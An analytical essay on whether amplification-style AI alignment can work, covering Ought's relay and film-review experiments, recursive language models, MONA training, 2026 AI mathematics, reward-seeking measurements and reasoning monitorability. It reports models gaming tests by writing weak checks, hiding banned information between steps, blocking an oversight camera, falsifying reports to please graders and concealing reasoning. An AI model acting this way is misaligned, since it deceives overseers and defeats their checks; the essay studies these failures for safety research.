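Shlegeris suggested a different test, in which a programmer works on a problem for ten minutes and then hands over notes and code to someone who hasn't seen them before. Ought ran such relays from September to November 2018, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers volunteered, started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

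The success rate of one in ten makes the method look worse than the evidence warrants. Forty-eight hours for 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, so many problems received no more time than a single person might have needed. The players also varied a lot in their skill at these puzzles, and some couldn't have solved them alone.

The longest relay is stronger evidence of a real difficulty. Forty-one people spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. By then the program was so complicated that nobody found the mistake in ten minutes. Another group's answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million.

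One participant described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it, which is the wide-state objection in practice. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

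Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than ordinary work on such puzzles. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and thought players might improve as they developed strategies. Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures. Relays also differ from amplification because the players work in a chain and can all see the overall task, while amplification uses a tree of workers who mostly can't.

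### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then switched its workers from producing answers to judging them. In this setup, called factored evaluation, experts produce an answer with an argument for it, and workers with little context judge the argument's steps. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a list of the group's projects, dates a presentation of these experiments to June 2019. Developers can train a model to copy workers who produce answers, but when workers judge answers, the model has to learn from their ratings, which brings back the risk that it will learn to fool them.

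Ought (2020) tested the method on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

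The analysis covered 49 claims, 25 of them false, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The system classified 65 per cent of claims correctly with one layer of quotations, and 69 per cent with an extra layer of smaller claims. The difference is about two claims, and Ought didn't treat it as an established improvement.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Under the most favourable rule for the deeper trees, the system accepted one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Under another reasonable rule, it accepted nine false claims.

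One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which Ebert meant as a comment on immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, including a mention that one activist had graduated from college, and no short quotation could convey it. In eight of the nine cases where judges wrongly accepted a claim, they overlooked that some part of it had no support, which is hard to point out in a rebuttal made only of quotations.

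Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on evaluators that almost never accept a bad proposal. Ought's judges accepted between 4 and 36 per cent of false claims, depending on the rule. Experts had designed the arguments for those claims to be persuasive, so the figures don't measure the share of random proposals that would fool an evaluator. But a strong search would also produce persuasive arguments, and it could make many more attempts than Ought's experts did. Ought called the method brittle and hoped that larger trees and better rebuttals would improve it.

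### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a deliberately one-sided rant, that the outcome of the relay had been predictable from ordinary working life. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would know how badly people split up intellectual work. He said that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but that they fail because coordination is scarce.

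His example was a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than the two of them could. Businesses have had strong financial reasons for centuries to close this gap, but they haven't found a general way to do it.

Like Christiano, Wentworth worried that persuasive messages could spread through the tree whether or not they were true. He thought good intentions wouldn't prevent this, because workers would still have to choose which messages to pass up the tree.

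A commenter with experience of engineering teams agreed with Wentworth. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they share much of the same understanding. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and someone who knows only lasers won't find it. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100, each working a tenth as long.

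Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. For one puzzle that would take a person about five hours, he had expected a relay to need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. He remained more hopeful about AI, partly because copies of one model should have less internal politics than a group of people. Developers can also teach a single model an elaborate way of cooperating and use it in every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And if each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can.

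Wentworth accepted the point about training but thought people should already be testing it if so much depended on it. The size of the tree did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai made the related objection that economists nearly always explain inefficiency in organisations by assuming that the members want different things, which the copies in HCH don't. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating which risks to allow. Most of the negotiation stopped after they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The residents trusted each other completely, so the price helped by conveying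 information rather than by restraining selfishness. Dai replied that exchanging information mostly takes labour, and an ideal HCH has an unlimited supply of it.

The criticism is strongest against the claim that people can divide any problem. Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but amplification needs a way to divide nearly all of it, and one part that cannot be divided can make the whole fail. A supporter of amplification agreed that it might work even if small groups of people could never solve a hard textbook exercise in short turns. This weakens the defence, because it makes failures like those Ought saw little evidence against amplification. Language models make larger tests possible, because a developer can afford to run a million copies and give them all the same instructions.

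### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ran such a test on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models that were asked for the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

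Long tasks punish small error rates. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has only an even chance of reaching move 693 without a mistake. Over the full puzzle it would make about 1,049 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is

0.999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the instructions. They asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

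1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)*ᵏ*).

At 99.9 per cent reliability, this gives the following results:

| Lead needed, *k* | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | About 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | About 99.9% |

When *k* is 3, three matching answers in a row settle a vote, so almost every move needs only three calls and the whole puzzle needs about three million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for much longer tasks.

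This saving depends on small steps. When one call produces *m* moves, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/*pᵐ*⁻¹, because votes count only if whole sequences match. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the factor is 2.7 for 1,000 moves per call and about 22,000 for 10,000 moves. A cheap model can also be a better choice than a more capable one. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning first, because it cost thousands of dollars less to use than the other commercial models they tested. With a required lead of three, it solved the 20-disk puzzle without error.

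The voting is a form of Christiano's reliability amplification, and the setting is unusually favourable to it. Each position has exactly one right move, so workers that answer correctly always agree, whereas Christiano expected them to propose different good answers. The errors were also mostly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong in both runs.

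A few steps were exceptions, including one that needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. The researchers reduced the risk of such shared misreadings by discarding badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, since long answers usually meant the model had become confused. They could recognise confusion this easily because each job was small.

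Every prompt gave the workers the strategy for solving the puzzle, which consists of two rules. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; if it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Anyone who follows these rules will solve a puzzle with an even number of disks, even without understanding why they work. Meyerson and colleagues provided the strategy to separate a model's ability to carry out instructions from its ability to have insights. Their result is therefore evidence that models can faithfully execute a given strategy on a very large scale, but not that they can discover one.

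They also argue that tiny jobs improve safety, because developers can restrict what each worker sees, audit it more easily and make collusion harder. This is plausible for the individual workers. But the two rules determined where all the disks went, and no worker could have told from its own move whether the destination was right. The safety of a system that pursued plans in the real world would depend just as heavily on the person or model that wrote its strategy.

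### Models that call themselves

A recursive language model writes its own strategy for dividing the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model at first receives little more than the text's length and a short sample. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls other copies of a model on any number of them. Results also stay in variables, so the main model can assemble a long answer without reading all of it.

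This is close to strong HCH, in which workers pass pointers to text that none of them could read in full. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a function Π to define the restriction on a worker. Π takes everything the system has written so far and returns the part that the model can see at that moment. A recursive model sees only the current subproblem and passes back only the answer when it finishes. An ordinary reasoning model sees everything it has written.

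Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the model it calls. The table gives scores out of 100. In the third column, the model could use the programming environment but couldn't call other models. This separates the benefit of storing the text outside the model from the benefit of dividing the work.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Environment, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
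|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify every item in a list and total the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Find all pairs of items that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Most of the gain on the last two tasks came from the environment. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit into its input. Once it could search them with code, calling other models added only three or four points. Dividing the work mattered much more for the two list tasks, which require a judgment about nearly every item. On the pairs task, a system can classify 1,000 items one at a time and use a short program to check all 499,500 pairs, so models don't have to judge each pair.

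The two methods in these comparisons didn't use the same amount of computing. On the first task, the undivided model cost an average of $0.14 per question and the version with one level of calls cost $0.43. An undivided model with three attempts might have closed some of that 12-point gap. Unequal computing is a much weaker explanation for the pairs result, since the divided system cost only two to three times as much and the undivided one scored almost nothing.

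Splitting the work further doesn't reliably help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66 on the code questions without calls but 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to programming mistakes, which spread when every worker has to write its own code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduces the experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Deeper recursion led them to make redundant calls, produce badly formatted answers and use far more text and time. As with reliability amplification, extra layers help only if the workers are already reliable enough.

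Models can learn to divide work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Its recursive performance on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. This training applied distillation by copying to the skill of splitting problems. In another experiment, they rewarded a small model for correct final answers on short texts, and it then did better on texts many times longer. Such outcome-based training selects whatever way of dividing the work leads to the reward.

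### Training a step without rewarding its later results

The alternative, process-based training, rewards each step because a judge considers it sensible. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in January 2025. They called their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. If *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it leads to a high total,

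*rₜ* + *rₜ₊₁* + *rₜ₊₂* + …,

with later rewards often counting for less. MONA uses only *rₜ* plus a score for how promising the action looks to a judge. The judge may think far ahead, but the training never tells the model which actions turned out to bring more reward later.

In one of the three environments used to test MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. If the program was supposed to sort a list, for example, code that returned every list unchanged would pass a test that checked only an empty list. Ordinary training taught the model to write weak tests like this, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. Under MONA, a judge rated the tests when the model wrote them, and whether the program later passed did not affect that rating, so the model had no incentive to make the tests easy.

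In a second environment, the model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan using the edited version. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to the nationality in apparently neutral text, which let it make the biased decision in the next step. MONA prevented this. The two steps could together defeat the purpose of the editing even if each looked fine on its own. This failure resembles the harmful combination of innocent tasks that Yudkowsky feared in a bureaucracy of workers.

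In the third environment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. It was supposed to deliver only one box, and a camera was there to stop it afterwards. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera's view with a box and then deliver more. An agent trained with MONA delivered one box and left the camera alone, as its designers wanted, though its measured reward was lower.

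MONA's main drawback is that a model can't use final results to learn which surprising early steps were useful. If a chemist's odd choice of solvent makes a reaction work three days later, outcome-based training can reinforce the choice even though nobody understood it. MONA reinforces it only if the judge sees its value in advance. A MONA-trained system can still exceed its judge where recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one, but it misses discoveries that only the outcome would reveal. These experiments were too small to measure how much this would limit a long research project. MONA also doesn't stop the model from fooling the judge within a single step.

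Christiano's proposal involves the same trade-off. Yudkowsky's cat was shaped by a connection between later results and earlier steps, and MONA cuts that connection. In these tests, this removed the learned schemes, which supports Christiano's view that misalignment comes from particular training pressures.

### Who supplied the method

Another test by Zhang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence on whether workers need to be given a method. They gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of interdependent subproblems, and in one version added hints on how to divide the problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

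| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, no hints | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics, a model that had to choose how to divide each problem solved about a fifth as many problems as it did without dividing them. With hints, it solved more than in either case. The same model did the work each time, so the workers could evidently solve the subproblems, and the difficulty was in choosing them. In chess and logic, the model did very well without hints, perhaps because it could write a program to do much of the work.

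Most of the clear successes were on tasks with a known method. Elkins's software needed only two examples because the rules of the lambda calculus are exact, and the million-move solution followed two rules included in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which models proposed and voted on their own ways to split a problem. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95 per cent accuracy. The models had probably seen suitable methods many times in training, though, because schoolchildren learn to break multiplication into smaller calculations.

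Results were much weaker when workers had to find the method themselves. Most relays failed, although players who inherited a well-defined subproblem could often solve it. The film-review experiment falls between the two groups. Experts had already divided the argument and the judges only had to check it, but the judges still missed evidence outside their own step. The recursive models did find useful ways to divide work on long texts, but those tasks mostly required making the same simple judgment many times, which is easier to plan than a proof or an invention.

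These experiments make it much harder to argue that small steps can't add up because errors accumulate, but they do little to answer Yudkowsky's objection that someone must first discover which steps to take. None of them attempted a task like his example of Hessian-free optimization, where no worker in the tree knows the method. Developers can train a model to discover the steps by rewarding it for dividing tasks in ways that lead to correct answers, but this reintroduces selection by results in the part of the system that decides what all the other workers will do.

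## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Developers of the strongest language models have mostly accepted selection for results. They reward models for correct final answers, and by the autumn of 2026 their models were settling mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky's claim that work beyond human ability comes from selecting for results, because the models also learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text, they can search for hours while answering, and developers sometimes set thousands of copies to work together. An amplified system could keep all of that and give up only the rewards for outcomes. Whether it could match these models depends on how much those rewards contribute.

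### Training on answers that a program can check

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and some of them first fine-tune it on examples of long working. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a question *x* and writes a response *y*. A program *V* then compares the final answer with the known solution or, if the response is code, runs tests on it. The reward is

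*r* = *V*(*x*, *y*),

which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward over all the questions.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 204, and two of the model's eight attempts end in 204. Training makes the text of those two attempts slightly more likely and the text of the other six slightly less likely. Because the working isn't graded, if one of the two attempts reached 204 through two mistakes that cancelled out, training strengthens those mistakes too.

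AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, and the rules of Go determined which attempts succeeded. The method therefore suits mathematics and programming much better than Christiano's transit system, which no program can score. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American in 2025 that the tasks that matter for general AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) describes it as a general-purpose model with very little training specific to the Olympiad. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that the team had also let it think for much longer, eventually for hours, and that the gains were surprising. Google's model reached the same standard that year. *Google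 and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as crediting both reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several approaches at once before it answers. So search at the time of answering helped both models, but neither company published figures that separate its effect from that of training.

### Whether the rewards add abilities

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has more often. They measured this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. As with attacks on an evaluator, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt succeeds at least once with probability

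1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average success rate from 3 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves 96 per cent of the problems on average and the trained model solves 50 per cent.

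Yue and colleagues found that, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, the trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematical test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 per cent ahead after 128 attempts. The base models also already had a fair chance of writing the working that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied had sharpened existing abilities and narrowed their range.

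Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Every answer on one of the tests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting a given answer right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the base model's rare successes. They found at least one correct derivation for 24 of 25 hard questions from a set of school-level problems, and for five of six hard questions from the examination, though six questions are too few to settle much. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

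*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. A curriculum orders training problems so that the model can learn from easier ones before it meets harder ones. Suppose a hard problem takes three unusual steps, and the base model takes each of them one time in 100. It then solves the problem once in a million attempts, so ordinary training would almost never have a success to reward. If easier problems first raise each step to one time in two, the model solves the hard problem once in eight attempts. This counts as a new ability by the pass@*k* measure with any practical *k*, even though the base model could already take every step.

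In this example, the two sides would be describing the same events and disagreeing partly about what counts as new. The important question for amplification is how far training can take a model from what people would write. The staged search for a page that fools the workers relied on the same arithmetic. A curriculum can lead a model to unfamiliar proofs, and could lead it just as efficiently to unfamiliar ways of fooling a grader.

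The results of Yue and colleagues are encouraging for Christiano in one respect. If one of the base model's 256 attempts is right, a developer with a secure evaluator could find it without any outcome-based training. But this takes 256 times as much computation for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does the search once, during training. Christiano thought a safe method could survive only a much smaller slowdown.

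They also found that distillation from a stronger model adds new patterns of reasoning to the weaker one. This is encouraging for the distillation step of Christiano's loop. But the stronger model must also acquire its abilities somehow, and the usual teachers are reasoning models that learned from outcomes.

Their experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and for mathematics they mostly used models trained on school and competition problems. They suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce abilities that the base model lacks. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning greatly, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of what limits the models of late 2026 have.

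### How the 2026 mathematics was produced

The largest results of 2026 came from three quite different arrangements.

| Result | Who did the work | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens |
| 722 papers on 372 problems, October | The same model, nearly always as one agent given one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average |
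| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | A start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model | Complete proof on the third day |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that their solutions can develop a singularity in finite time, at which point the motion stops being smooth. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's figures for the effort, including 2.7 million messages between agents, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. By these figures, each agent sent an average of 270 messages and wrote an average of 13 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels.

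This run resembles amplification in that a great many workers exchanged short messages about a problem that no person had solved. But the agents had no trusted human at the top of a tree, each did an enormous amount of work, and the model they ran could already do research mathematics alone. We therefore can't tell from the run whether workers who each understand very little could have found the proof. We also don't know how much the teamwork added, because OpenAI didn't report what a single agent would have achieved with the same budget.

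The run had a kind of head start. OpenAI began it on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had in fact been working on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen their work and that the proofs differed significantly, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even without such data, knowing that a problem can be solved makes it more sensible to spend millions of dollars on it.

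The October release is better evidence about single agents. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. At the time of release, 42 per cent came with complete certificates in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements in other ways, so the model wasn't just searching for counterexamples.

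Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result took between one and 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many. Superhuman mathematics evidently does not require dividing work among thousands of agents, though doing so may still matter for the hardest problems.

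One of the exceptions to the standard procedure was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved in 199 pages that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing strip of that region. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper develops a new sieve (a method for counting primes), and its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Four other papers in the release cite it.

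Yudkowsky had asked how workers could invent Hessian-free optimization without understanding it. The zeta proof is at least as impressive an invention, but it doesn't answer his question, because the model that produced it had learned a great deal of mathematics. The proof does cast doubt on the idea that new concepts can come only from a mind that works entirely differently from today's models, since it needed only a sufficiently good combination of known methods.

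The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The start-up Physical Superintelligence, quoted in a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says its system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and that Lean checked it. To work that long without a finished answer, a system has to drop failed approaches and return to the target. This is the behaviour Soares meant by "wanting" when he linked it to success at long tasks. Here the developers had set the target, a fixed mathematical statement.

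### The predictions of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky said he suspected that just making GPT-style models larger would not produce true general intelligence. He thought GPT-3 worked through a huge number of shallow memorised patterns, and that its training had never pushed it to find deeper ways of solving problems. Nobody has tested this prediction cleanly, because developers didn't rely on size alone. They also trained models with rewards for solving problems, the sort of pressure he thought was missing, and the models became much better at solving them.

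Ngo counted GPT-3 as some evidence that reasoning can be separated from the pursuit of goals, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had first needed to train language models on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments to get them to reason. The outcome lies between these two cases. The base models that Yue and colleagues studied could reason correctly, but unreliably, and developers turned to reinforcement learning to make them reliable.

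Yudkowsky's concession about theorem proving is harder to assess. He allowed that a shallow system without agency might prove theorems beyond human reach. AI systems have now proved such theorems, but not systems of that kind. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model behind the company's October papers as an "internal frontier model" that OpenAI is working to release. It is a general model that excels at mathematics. Physical Superintelligence also used a general model, made by Anthropic.

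This fits his red-car argument, but it doesn't show that a narrow prover was impossible. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build general models and, once they had them, little reason to build a separate system for proofs. The 2026 results also can't show that superhuman mathematics requires dangerous goals. The models were searching for proofs, which Lean can check, and nothing in the published accounts of these runs suggests that they pursued anything else. Any danger comes from the other things a general model can do.

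The public record doesn't show how much of this ability came from outcome-based training. OpenAI's statement doesn't include details of how the model was trained. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and, as Leech and colleagues note, released prompts only for those ten. Separating the contribution of outcome-based training would require a comparison with the base model or with the same model at an earlier stage of training, and neither company has released one.

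### Whether rewards teach models to seek reward

Premise 3 of the objection, that strong goal-directed search is dangerous wherever it runs, depends on what goals models learn. A model trained on outcomes could learn to solve the problem it is given, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two behaviors look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A model from late in training reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4. Such written reasoning is some evidence of reward-seeking, but models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and may distrust a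 claim placed in the prompt. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks.

They made two copies of each model. One learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

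grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the leadership likes them).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that testing a single belief would give an ambiguous result, because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

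The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to be larger in later versions, whether the grader's rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. When the researchers set those other authorities against one another, the gap stayed small. So the training had made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

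Coding style is harmless, but the same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, while the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

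Two checks make the measure more credible. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model before that training. Models that Højmark and colleagues trained to flatter one authority had their largest gap in that authority's favour. However, the main result comes from a single run of a model that OpenAI hadn't yet safety-trained, and released models may behave better.

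Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four kinds of environment with hidden loopholes, such as a score they could tamper with, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its real training environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's own training system.

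### Why varied training may favour it

*Physics of RL* proposes a simple mathematical model as an explanation. Each kind of task has its own habits that earn reward, while reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward, earns reward in all of them. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every pattern that earned reward. Each habit starts with weight 100 and reward-seeking with weight 1. If all the rounds use one kind of task, both double 20 times and the habit stays 100 times stronger. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit doubles only twice and reaches 400, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times and passes a million.

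In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Ngo about patterns that help with many subproblems.

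But trying to do what the user wants also earns reward on nearly every kind of task, so it competes with reward-seeking. It probably starts out more common, since people write about helping one another far more than about graders, and varied training should strengthen it too. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, so its spread depends partly on how often graders make mistakes. Secure evaluation, which Christiano's scheme needs in any case, should therefore help limit it.

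A model that seeks reward also won't necessarily try to take over the world. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker may care only about the reward for its current actions. In that case, its copies share no common goal, and developers might satisfy many such models with few resources. Redwood considers reward-seekers easier to defend against than models that scheme towards a long-term aim, but also more likely to arise, and it expects vastly superhuman reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk. The evidence so far supports a moderate form of premise 3. Outcome-based training can produce a model with goals its developers didn't intend, but nobody has shown that these goals extend far into the future.

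The results apply most directly to the version of amplification that trains the model on ratings. Such a model is trained to score well with a grader, even if the ratings concern single steps, as they do in MONA. A model that only copies the amplified system's answers has no grader, but it could still pick up reward-seeking from workers that had it, for example if the workers were copies of a reasoning model.

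Reward-seeking also makes these systems harder to test. OpenAI's alignment researchers note that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. An experimenter will learn less from the blender test, for example, if the model behaves well because it expects to be graded.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Amplification keeps its reasoning in written questions and answers so that people or other workers can check it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

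Each worker in the tree is also a model, and the transcript contains only what it writes. Suppose a worker has to compare two suppliers. If it can silently do only arithmetic and simple comparisons, it has to write out the rest of its reasoning, which a checker can follow. If it can also silently work out which recommendation will please the reader, its written comparison may be accurate but play no part in its choice. Developers can leave less room for silent work by making the steps smaller, but they then have to keep shrinking the steps as models improve, and smaller steps make it harder to handle problems that have to be considered as a whole.

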